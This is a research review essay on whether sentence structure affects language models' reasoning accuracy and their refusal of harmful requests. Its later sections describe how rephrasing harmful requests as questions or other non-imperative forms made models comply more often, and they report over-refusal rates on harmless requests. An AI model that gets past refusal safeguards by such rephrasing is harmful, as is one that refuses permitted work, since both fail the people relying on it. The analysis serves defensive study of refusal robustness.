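A model that reads a sentence correctly may still reason badly from it, and grammar could contribute in two ways. First, a convoluted sentence may add processing load, using up capacity that the model needs for the rest of the problem. If so, convoluted sentences should reduce accuracy whatever they are about. Second, the model may have learned to associate a certain sentence pattern with a certain type of task during training, so the pattern may prompt the usual answer or method even when the task has changed. This association could cause errors even with short, simple sentences.

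Researchers have reported large effects of both kinds, but their experiments changed more than syntax or left the right answer unclear. In the best direct measurement so far, rewriting only the syntax lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but that test mostly measures knowledge.

### Dependency locality theory

The load explanation comes from research on human memory. In 1998, the psycholinguist Edward Gibson proposed dependency locality theory (DLT), in which readers do two kinds of work as they go through a sentence. They connect new words to the earlier words they belong with, such as a verb to its subject (integration), and they keep track of what the sentence still needs, such as a verb after a subject (storage).

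Integration gets harder with distance, which the theory measures in new discourse referents. A discourse referent is a person, thing or event that the reader has to represent, and each new one between two connected words costs one unit. These sentences adapt an example from Warren and Gibson (2002), in *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity*:

- The nanny who the agency which the neighbors recommended sent resigned.
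- The neighbors recommended the agency which sent the nanny who resigned.

Both sentences contain the same eleven words and describe the same events. In the first, connecting "resigned" to "the nanny" has a difficulty of five units: the agency, the neighbors, the recommending, the sending and the resigning. Replacing "the neighbors" with "you" lowers the difficulty to four, because "you" isn't someone new to the reader. Warren and Gibson asked 40 people to rate the difficulty of similar sentences. Those with "I" or "you" in the innermost clause seemed easier than those with a short name, "they" or a phrase like "the scientist". In the theory, a sentence's overall difficulty depends largely on its hardest point.

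The evidence from human readers is mixed. Two reading experiments by Grodner and Gibson (2005) supported the role of distance, but *Modeling Memory Effects in a Head-Final Language With Category Locality* reports that integration cost did not predict reading difficulty, just as it had failed to in earlier work on English texts. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) measured how long 475 people spent on the main verb of sentences such as "The violinist leaves the stage". The average was 490 ms with nothing between the subject and verb. With four words between them, it was 512 ms for "in the large orchestra", 539 ms for "that followed the conductor" and 583 ms for "that the conductor followed". Nine words containing two relative clauses should have been harder still, but people took only 504 or 553 ms, depending on the type of clause.

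Nusbaumer and colleagues also found that surprisal from several kinds of language model underestimated these slowdowns. A transformer keeps earlier words available without decay, so there is no strong reason to expect human memory limits to apply to it. Researchers have to test for such limits in the models' own errors.

### A complexity score for maths problems

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, turned the theory into a score for maths problems. A parser first links each word to its head, the word it depends on. The score then combines three quantities:

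score = (total integration ÷ content words) + (highest storage ÷ all words) + content words

Content words here are nouns, names, numbers and verbs. A word's integration cost is the number of content words between it and its head, and its storage cost is the number of expectations still unmet at that word.

The paper's example is "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday." It has five content words: "Melissa", "brushes", "12", "horses" and "Monday". "Horses" depends on "brushes" with "12" in between, which adds 1 to the integration total. The paper's explanation ends there, but by the same rule "on" adds 2, because it also depends on "brushes", with "12" and "horses" in between. Total integration is 3. If storage counts only verbs still to come, its highest value is 1, at "Melissa". The score is 3/5 + 1/6 + 5, or about 5.8.

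The content words supply 5 of those 5.8 points. Williamson and colleagues call the score length-independent because they divide the first two terms, but the third is a raw count that grows with every sentence. Applying the formula to the sentences about the nanny gives a sense of the consequences:

| Text | Integration term | Storage term | Content words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.8 |
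| The neighbors recommended the agency which sent the nanny who resigned. | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 |
| The nanny who the agency which the neighbors recommended sent resigned. | 2.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday. She feeds 3 dogs on Friday. | 0.7 | 0.1 | 9 | 9.8 |

Two sentences that a young child could follow score higher than one that most adults would have to read several times. Nesting the clauses about the nanny adds 2.5 points, while adding a simple sentence about dogs adds 4.

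The score also counts numbers as content words, so "12 horses" adds two to it, whereas dependency locality theory would treat the phrase as one referent. Problems with more quantities usually need more arithmetic steps, so the score rises with mathematical difficulty as well as with length.

### Accuracy before and after rephrasing

Williamson and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of school maths problems. For each model, they compared the average complexity score of the problems it failed with that of the problems it solved. On GSM8K, the hardest set, the failed problems averaged 2.8 to 5.2 points higher for all five models. The gaps were smaller on SVAMP and ASDiv. On MultiArith, the problems that three of the five models failed were slightly simpler on average than those they solved.

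A gap of 3 to 5 points on GSM8K could mean that failed problems had more complex sentence structure, or equally that they contained three to five more nouns, verbs and numbers. Comparing only the integration term, between problems with the same length and number of steps, would help separate these explanations.

The researchers then rephrased every problem that a model had failed. For each one, they searched the problems that the model had solved for the one with the most similar grammatical structure. Llama 3 8B rewrote the failed problem to follow that structure, and the original model tried again. These are the accuracies before and after, in per cent:

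| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 → 46.0 | 61.7 → 68.9 | 77.6 → 82.4 | 59.6 → 68.7 |
| Granite 7B | 24.0 → 35.7 | 44.4 → 56.3 | 50.0 → 65.5 | 64.1 → 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 → 83.3 | 79.9 → 83.9 | 94.8 → 98.3 | 81.4 → 86.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 → 59.7 | 63.3 → 71.6 | 70.7 → 85.2 | 47.3 → 59.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5 → 88.9 | 92.4 → 93.9 | 97.1 → 97.6 | 91.8 → 93.6 |

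Altogether, the models corrected 1,837 of their wrong answers, or about 22%. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from unfamiliar syntax rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

The "after" figures add the recovered answers to the original score. They are true accuracies only if the model would still solve every problem it solved before once those problems were rephrased, which nobody tested. Llama solved about 995 GSM8K problems in their original wording and recovered 103 more after rephrasing. The gain would disappear if rephrasing caused Llama to get just over a tenth of the 995 wrong. For Qwen, about one in twenty would be enough.

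The researchers rephrased only the questions that the models failed, so regression to the mean may also explain some of the improvement. They did not ask those questions again in the original wording, but that would have been a weak control because the models always chose the most probable token and would mostly have repeated their answers. A better control would be to reword the questions without changing their syntax, for example by only renaming the characters.

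Such rewrites can change many answers. In *Fragile Reasoning*, renaming the characters in GSM8K problems turned a right answer into a wrong one in 18 to 27% of pairs, depending on the model, and writing "$5" as "5 dollars" did so in 40 to 63%. The 63% figure is hard to believe because it exceeds the share of GSM8K that Mistral solved at all in Williamson and colleagues' test, and faulty scoring may have inflated it. But if even part of the effect is real, some of the 1,837 recoveries would have followed from any change to the wording.

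Many of the rewrites also made the problems shorter and clearer. One 60-word ASDiv problem describes a girl's birthday, a circus in town and a conversation at the ticket booth before asking what seven tickets cost. The 25-word rewrite leaves out the booth. Another rewrite changes "bucks" to "dollars", and a third replaces a clumsy question about "doorbell rings" with a question about the total. Any of these changes might help a model that had no trouble with the original grammar.

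One annotator checked ten pairs and judged that rephrasing had preserved the meaning in all of them. The models had answered all ten correctly after rephrasing. With a recovery rate of 22%, this would almost never happen in a random sample, so the ten must have come from the successes. They therefore provide little evidence about how often rephrasing changed a problem's meaning.

The pattern of recoveries is also awkward for the theory:

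| Dataset | Extra complexity of failed problems, range over five models | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.8 to 5.2 | 19% |
| SVAMP | 0.8 to 1.6 | 21% |
| ASDiv | 0.2 to 2.0 | 24% |
| MultiArith | −0.4 to 2.1 | 35% |

Rephrasing helped least on GSM8K, where failed problems had the highest complexity scores relative to solved ones, and most on MultiArith, where complexity hardly predicted failure. If syntactic complexity had caused the failures, rephrasing should have helped most on GSM8K. GSM8K problems may be too hard for some of these models in any wording. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that arithmetic or planning, not grammar, caused most of the errors.

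Williamson and colleagues' explanation is closer to learned association than to load. They suggest that models use syntax to decide what kind of problem they are facing, and so apply a familiar method in the wrong place. But the experiment made problems simpler and more familiar at the same time, so it can't show whether load or learned association caused the failures. The choice of template sentence is also a problem, because the more closely a failed problem matches the solved one, the less likely it is that their shared structure caused the failure.

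### What a controlled version would need

The paper's appendix proposes a better procedure, which the researchers did not have time to run. They would rephrase the quarter of problems with the highest complexity scores, including those the model had solved, and compare accuracy before and after. This would count new errors as well as recoveries, but it would still select long problems and allow the rewriting to shorten them.

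Writing new problems would avoid this. In the following invented pair, both sentences contain the same 19 words and numbers:

- The box that the crate that the pallet outweighs by 9 kg outweighs by 4 kg weighs 6 kg.
- The pallet outweighs by 9 kg the crate that outweighs by 4 kg the box that weighs 6 kg.

The question is how much the crate weighs, and the correct answer is 10 kg. A reader who attaches the first verb to the crate would get 15 kg. The second sentence, which is the control, is slightly stiff, but that makes it more difficult and so makes an effect harder to detect.

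As with the clerk problems, a comprehension question and a longer version would help separate misreading from worse reasoning. The comprehension question could ask how much heavier the crate is than the box, and the longer version could ask for the total weight of seven such crates and three such boxes, which is 88 kg.

Even this pair would not show that load was responsible, because nested sentences are also rare. One could test whether rarity explains the effect by training a copy of the model on many nested sentences unrelated to weights or arithmetic. If the effect disappeared, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

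### Sentence patterns and subject domains

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested the association explanation more directly in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by studying syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows the sequence adverb, verb, name, verb. If a model has seen that sequence mostly in questions about geography, it might answer "France" without using the other words. A model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps roughly the same sequence but means nothing.

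To control what the models had learned, the researchers trained them on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia. Each domain was a kind of fact, such as the country something belongs to or the genre of a work, and had its own single template. The wording was deliberately vague. Nintendo and Japan, for example, were described only as having an association, so the template was the only clue that the missing word was a country.

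Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and tested each with five versions of every template. The table shows the wording for countries and the percentage of answers the instruction-tuned models got right. The first number in each pair is for the domain's own template, and the second is for a template from another domain.

| Version | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
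| Exact | Nintendo is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonym | Nintendo is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonym | Nintendo is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Disfluent | Nintendo operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
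| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Nintendo and | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the exact wording, using another domain's template lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Accuracy fell about as much in the models without instruction tuning, and larger models were not consistently better. The errors suggest that the models had learned to associate each template with a kind of answer. For example, one model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain" because the answer in that template had always been a category.

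It is less clear that the models made a mistake. Catalonia is associated with Spain, but also with Barcelona and with the idea of a province, and the sentence does not specify which answer is correct. During training, only the template indicated this, so relying on it was sensible. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a template as a cue, but not that the cue overrides meaning. Testing that would require putting a clear question about a country into the genre template and checking whether the model still named a genre.

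The antonym results may be weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more when the words were supposed to mean the opposite, but in the country example, "to lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative that comes close to meaning "to be attached". The model may have answered "Japan" because the sentence still described a connection.

The disfluent version isolates syntax best because it keeps the sequence of parts of speech and replaces nearly all the words. If the models had relied on that sequence alone, accuracy should have been much higher with the domain's own template than with a borrowed one, but it was no higher in any of the three models. The synonym and antonym versions did show large differences, but they also share small words such as "is", "to" and "a" with the original. Those words, or the general sense of the sentence, may explain much of the association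 that Shaib and colleagues attribute to syntax.

### Memorised pairs

"France" is a likely answer to almost any short question that mentions Paris, because the two names appear together so often. A model that had memorised the pair would answer "France" to the nonsense question without using the question's grammar.

Shaib and colleagues recognise this possibility and point out that the two explanations predict different results. A model that has memorised the pairs should answer correctly with any template, while one relying on a learned association should fail when the template changes. The trained OLMo models' accuracy dropped sharply with borrowed templates, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. It probably explains part of the results, since these models still gave the expected answer about half the time with a borrowed template and about a fifth of the time when the sentence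 was nonsense. Training on invented places and companies would remove any pairs the models already knew.

The researchers also tested released models, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. For one task, the model had to label the sentiment of a tweet, and for another, E-SNLI, it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are the percentages correct when synonyms replaced words in the instruction:

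| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |

"In-domain" has a different meaning here. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates were in each model's training data, so they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered that item correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. This selection alone can produce an accuracy gap between the two groups. An instruction that works is likely to work again after a few words are replaced with synonyms, and an unclear one is likely to fail again, whatever the model has learned about syntax.

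The groups also seem to have been very small, since Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores for tweets are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. On in-domain E-SNLI items, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when the instruction contained random words but only 44% of the time when it contained synonyms, a gap that neither a learned association nor memorisation would predict.

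Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's nearly equal E-SNLI scores as memorisation, but the model may instead have inferred the task from the two sentences and the list of possible answers, and made little use of the instruction. The results for the antonym instructions also have another possible explanation. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o mini sometimes gave the tweet's actual sentiment, possibly because it failed to process "not", as models have in other tests of negation.

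The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo is known to have trained on these datasets. They did not test reasoning models, though Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that they hope to. Most of their tasks also require little reasoning, since completing a fact or labelling a tweet takes one step. A learned association could strongly affect those tasks and still have little effect on a problem that a model solves over several hundred words.

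### Changing only the syntax

*Same Meaning, Different Scores*, from February 2026, comes closest to directly measuring the effect of sentence structure on reasoning accuracy. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues used a parser to find sentences that allowed a standard grammatical change, such as active to passive or "gave him a book" to "gave a book to him". Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the main clause and left embedded clauses alone. Twenty-three models answered both versions of every question, so the comparison counted both losses and gains.

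On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 1.64 points. The drop was statistically significant in 19 of the 23 models and never exceeded 2.4 points. Accuracy also fell in models designed to reason before answering, by 1.8 points for GPT-5 mini and 2.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 for syntactic rewrites, but this comparison exaggerates the difference between vocabulary and syntax. In one question, the correct answer was "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory. The synonym version changed it to "Ladder of necessities", which a student who knew the theory might well miss. The syntactic rewrites probably contain some errors too, which would make the true effect of syntax smaller than 1.64 points. However, the syntactic changes were mild,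 and most of the resulting sentences are not hard to read, so a small average effect of passives is weak evidence about the effect of double embedding or reduced relatives.

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) used an even simpler change. It asked models whether one event causes another, then whether the second "is caused by" the first. The answers disagreed more than they should have, even in reasoning models. The paper attributes this to a tendency to expect the cause to come first. That would be a kind of learned association with the order of events rather than with a grammatical pattern.

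Few studies from 2026 vary only syntax in reasoning problems, and the closest ones also change something else. In *Magenta* (2026), paraphrasing 30 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, lowered a large model's accuracy from 90% to 86.7% (one extra error) and a small model's from 80% to 70% (three extra errors), but the paraphrases changed words as well as structure. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that shuffling the conditions of a logic problem changed accuracy, sometimes for the better, but it reordered whole statements without changing their grammar. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examined what goes wrong inside a model when a maths problem includes an irrelevant clause, which adds content as well as structure.

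Thinking mode makes the question harder to study because it can change how a model reads as well as how it calculates. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compared the same open models with thinking off and on, or with less and more of it. In 30 of 40 models, more thinking led to more literal readings of "some" and "or". For example, "some" was more often interpreted as compatible with "all". This result concerns word meaning rather than syntax, but it suggests caution when comparing the two modes. If thinking raises accuracy on nested problems, the model may be reading them better, reasoning better or both.

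*A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) tested reading without requiring models to draw conclusions. The models translated sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked the translations. GPT-5 and a much smaller model, T5, both did worse on sentences with coordination, such as phrases joined by "and", and on sentences with prepositional phrases. Only one of them did worse on passives. The study compared different sentences instead of matched pairs, so length could explain some of the difference. An experimenter could give the same models matched problems to translate and, separately, to solve. Wrong answers to problems that a model had translated correctly would then point to failures in reasoning.

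The problems would have to be harder than those Williamson and colleagues used. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were nearly perfect on standard school problems. When a model gets almost everything right, we can't use easy problems to tell whether a nested sentence has made its reasoning less reliable.

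## Does grammatical form change whether a model refuses?

In the main study of this question, all 16 open models refused harmful requests less reliably when the requests were phrased in some grammatical forms than in others. The examples used to teach models to refuse seem to be part of the cause, and training on more varied examples reduced the problem. But turning a command into a question also changes what the speaker seems to want, so syntax may not explain the whole effect.

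Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already reported that a request's tense could affect whether a model refused it. Shaib and colleagues had also found that learned associations between sentence patterns and subject areas could affect refusal.

### Eight forms of the same request

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) started with a benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious because they cover similar topics. All 200 are phrased as commands. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each one in seven other forms, which varied the mood (command, question, statement or conditional), the tense, the voice, and whether a verb or a noun expressed the action. They checked samples by hand.

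They then gave each harmful request to each model ten times. They used a classifier called WildGuard to judge the responses, and counted a request as a failure if at least one of the ten responses gave harmful help. Every model had a higher failure rate for the worst form than for imperatives, with gaps ranging from 15 percentage points in Tulu 3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B. The same form was worst in all 16 models, so the gap doesn't come from selecting whichever form happened to do worst in each model. Larger models didn't consistently have smaller gaps, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the wider one.

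Counting ten attempts makes differences look bigger than they are in a single reply. If a model gives harmful help with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If the chance of failure on each attempt, p, is 1%, the failure rate over ten attempts is about 10%. If p is 5%, the rate is about 40%, so a difference of 4 points per attempt becomes 30 points over ten attempts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model studied separately, the gap was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 when the model gave only its most probable answer. The ten-attempt measure is still reasonable for safety, because people can repeat a request.

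The WildGuard classifier is another source of uncertainty. Klerings and colleagues labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard missed an answer that they counted as compliance, so the true failure rates may be higher. The sample is too small to show whether WildGuard makes more mistakes with some forms than with others, because 16 models and eight forms make 128 combinations. WildGuard agreed less well with people on *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe requests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.83 in this study.

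*SORRY-Bench* also contains some evidence that rephrasing a request as a question does not always make a model less likely to refuse. It tested eight older models on requests rephrased as questions, with one response per request. Compared with the original wording, compliance fell by 1 to 13 points in six of the models and rose by 2 points in each of the other two.

### Refusing harmless requests

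Over-refusal also varied with form, although Klerings and colleagues report the full breakdown only for Gemma 2 2B. That model refused between 8% and 30% of the harmless requests, depending on the form. Imperatives had the second-highest rate, at 25%. The two forms with the highest refusal rates for harmless requests also had the highest rates for harmful ones.

This suggests that form partly shifts the model's general readiness to refuse. With both kinds of error counted equally, Gemma 2 2B made the right decision on 83 to 91% of the 200 requests in each form, and on 87.5% of the imperatives. Its overall accuracy varied less across forms than either of its error rates. In an evaluation with only harmful requests, imperatives would have looked like the form the model handled best, even though some of that success came from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

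The imperative form alone doesn't cause refusals. Klerings and colleagues gave three other models 60 everyday requests in the imperative, and the models refused at most 1% of them. They refused 10 to 35% of the harmless requests that look suspicious.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also found that false refusals varied with how a prompt was paraphrased. The variation was large when models had to judge whether a text was offensive and almost absent when they had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. But the paraphrases also differed in how firmly they required an answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

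### Detecting harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because the new form hides the harm, or because it registers the harm and doesn't act on it. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues used a probe to classify requests from a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity over all the words in a request and calculated one average pattern for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, using 70% of the imperatives. They then scored new requests by which pattern they resembled more:

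score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

The probe classified a request as harmful if the score, averaged over the model's layers, was positive. It was right about 70% of the time on the remaining imperatives and about equally often on the same requests in the other seven forms, even though failure rates varied widely between forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm in every form but don't always respond to it by refusing.

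The stability is suggestive, but 70% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%. The rewritten requests also keep much of the original vocabulary, so a probe that had only learned which words tend to occur in harmful requests would be just as stable across forms. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

Other research supports the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two internal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one associated with harmful content and one with refusal. In some of the later layers, the two were almost independent, so a model could represent a request as harmful without moving towards a refusal. Sometimes, when a model gave harmful help, the harm signal reappeared while it was writing its answer, too late to lead to a refusal.

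In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced when these representations form in OLMo 3 7B. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. Its refusal direction formed mostly during post-training and had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model, where 1 would mean the same direction. In causal tests on OLMo 3, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what influenced it lay outside the broader moral representation. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on broader moral content, so models may differ. None of these tests varied grammar, so a grammatical cue could still influence refusal. If one does, post-training is the obvious place to look for its origin.

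### A feature for imperatives

Klerings and colleagues looked for such a cue inside Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, and a language model had already written a short label for each. The search had four steps:

1. Measure the refusal signal, which is how strongly the model's internal state points in the refusal direction.
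2. Take harmful requests that the model had answered, and calculate which features in its early layers would raise the refusal signal most if they were stronger.
3. Keep the features that were more active for imperatives than for another grammatical form in unrelated text.
4. Choose those whose labels concern grammar or phrasing, then strengthen or weaken them while the model processes a request.

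The feature with the largest effect was labeled as relating to imperative verbs and commands. When the researchers strengthened it, Gemma 2 2B refused all 97 non-imperative harmful requests that it had previously answered. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing 23 of the 100 harmful imperatives, but gave harmful help with only 8 of them. The remaining refusals must have depended on something else, presumably the harm itself.

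Strengthening three random features by the same amount changed 18% of the answers to refusals, on average, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. The gap between 18% and 100% is large, but random features are a weak comparison because the second step had selected the imperative feature for raising the refusal signal. Some effect on refusal was therefore expected. A better control would be features that raise the signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar.

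The feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. Klerings and colleagues interpret this as a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal needs both a sign of harm and a sign of a command. On this account, the harmless requests changed less often because they contain only a faint sign of harm. A feature that simply pushed the model towards refusal would produce much the same result. Strengthening the feature during ordinary requests, such as the 60 everyday ones, would help decide between these explanations, because an AND-gate should leave nearly all of them unaffected.

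Klerings and colleagues found features with similar effects in two larger models. Strengthening them turned 97% of the harmful answers into refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B. The features' labels mention instructions and requests for guidance, which describe what a user wants as much as the form of a verb. The labels are rough, and the researchers warn against taking them literally, but they leave open whether the models respond to grammar or to the purpose that grammar usually signals.

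### Imperatives in post-training data

If post-training creates the link between imperatives and refusal, its data should contain many imperatives. Klerings and colleagues took the English prompts in the post-training datasets of three open model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, and classified the last sentence of each as an imperative or a question. Imperatives made up 59 to 87% of the prompts, depending on the family and the training stage. Between 96 and 97% of the prompts were in the active voice.

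Ordinary users write more varied prompts than that. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more often indirect or fragmentary, and the share that spelled out the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points. Training data dominated by full commands may therefore be becoming less representative of real use.

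However, the overall share of imperatives doesn't explain refusal well. Most post-training examples show a model carrying out a request, so seeing many imperatives should teach it to obey them. Refusal should depend instead on how often each form is paired with a refusal. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples had a more balanced mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both families showed the weakness. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the remaining data, but counting sentence forms can't establish the cause.

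### Retraining with varied syntax

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from training new models. Klerings and colleagues took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it to imitate good responses from a tenth of Tulu 3's data. They reduced the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% to limit over-refusal. One version had no safety examples, one had safety examples only in the imperative, and one had them in a mixture of forms. These are the failure rates over ten attempts, in per cent:

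| Harmful requests | No safety examples | Imperative examples only | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperatives | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Other seven forms, lowest to highest | 27 to 90 | 5 to 85 | 7 to 13 |
| Average of all eight forms | 66 | 41 | 12 |

A model trained only on imperatives never failed on imperatives, but it failed on 85% of requests in the grammatical form it handled worst. Training on mixed examples reduced the failure rate for that form to 8%. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than 3 points.

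Despite this improvement, failures on imperatives rose from 0% to 23%. Imperatives became the worst case, so the highest failure rate across all eight forms fell from 85% to 23%, not to 8%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that failures on imperatives rose because the mixture contained fewer imperative safety examples and the rest of the training data still encouraged the model to follow commands.

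A hypothetical dataset shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose it has 8,000 harmless imperatives and 2,000 harmless requests in other forms, all with helpful answers, plus 80 harmful requests with refusals. If all 80 are imperatives, about 1 imperative in 100 comes with a refusal, and no other request does. If the 80 are divided equally among eight forms, about 1 imperative in 800 comes with a refusal, compared with about 1 in 30 of the other requests. The refused requests are now more varied in form, but a model trained on this dataset would learn to associate refusal with the other forms instead of with imperatives.

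A model trained on such data might refuse too many harmless questions. Klerings and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the retrained models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from recognizing harmful requests better and how much from refusing more often whenever a prompt isn't a command.

The version trained without safety examples also had failure rates that varied widely between forms, and its worst form was the same as after imperative-only training. Unbalanced safety examples can't have caused that variation, but they did increase it. Adding imperative refusals widened the gap between imperatives and the worst form from 52 to 85 points. The rest of the variation may come from pretraining, the helpful examples, or differences in what the requests ask for.

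The experiment also tested the model on the forms it had trained on, with rewrites from the same Llama model, so it doesn't show that varied training protects against an unfamiliar form. Testing that would require leaving one form out of the training mixture and then testing the model on it. A second control could train on the same number of differently worded imperatives to check whether varied vocabulary alone explains the benefit.

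Klerings and colleagues' retraining covered only the first stage of post-training. In the released Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models, the gap between forms was already present after that stage, and later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others. The training method probably matters as well as the data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied three models and found that different post-training methods led to different internal mechanisms for refusal. No method achieved robust refusal while also preserving general ability and leaving behaviour that small edits could correct.

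### Grammar or purpose?

An invariance test requires two forms with the same meaning, and it's doubtful that a command and a question ever have exactly the same meaning. Šekrst and Karlić distinguish prompts by speech act, which is what a speaker does with a sentence. A prompt can be used to request a task or to seek information, directly or indirectly. Only a document satisfies a command to produce one, but an explanation may satisfy a question on the same subject.

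A model that treats the two differently may therefore be responding to a real difference. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine production models and found that refusal depended heavily on whether a request sought usable content or an explanation. Klerings and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only responses that WildGuard judged harmful. But that judgement is binary, so a vague answer and a detailed one can count equally. Grading each response by how much practical help it gave would show whether the failures are equally serious in every grammatical form.

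Two of the eight forms allow a fairer comparison because both are questions in the same tense and differ only in voice, so the speaker wants the same thing in each. With one response per request, Gemma 2 2B's failures on the two forms differed by one request in 100. In the model trained only on imperative refusals, the difference over ten attempts was 11 points. Grammar may well have an effect when the purpose stays the same, but in these cases the effect was far smaller than the gap between imperatives and the worst form.

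An experimenter could separate grammar from purpose by crossing them in a two-by-two design. They would write clear requests for a finished product and clear requests for an explanation, phrasing each as both a command and a question. People who didn't know the hypothesis would confirm that the two versions meant the same thing. Any remaining difference in refusal between commands and questions would then be much better evidence of a syntax-triggered failure.

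### Repairs that protect harmless requests

Training a model to refuse requests in more grammatical forms risks more over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A harmful training request usually also contains harmless parts, such as a polite opening or an ordinary task. When a model learns to refuse the whole request, it can also learn to refuse those parts elsewhere. The researchers removed the harmful content from their training requests and tested a Llama 3 model on what remained. The model refused 4% of these harmless remainders before training and 100% after training with refusals alone.

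To fix this, the researchers trained the model to answer the harmless remainders. When trained with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the model refused 96% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in a benchmark, and nearly as large a share of ordinary maths problems. With only 248 examples matched to the harmful requests, it refused 56% of the benchmark requests and 1% of the maths problems, but failure rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases.

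The same idea could fix the imbalance in the syntax experiment. For every refusal in a given form, the training data would include a helpful answer to a similar harmless request in that form, so the form would no longer predict refusal. Nobody has yet reported a test of this combination. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the training responses instead of the requests, and reduces false refusals by replacing stock phrases with specific reasons for declining.

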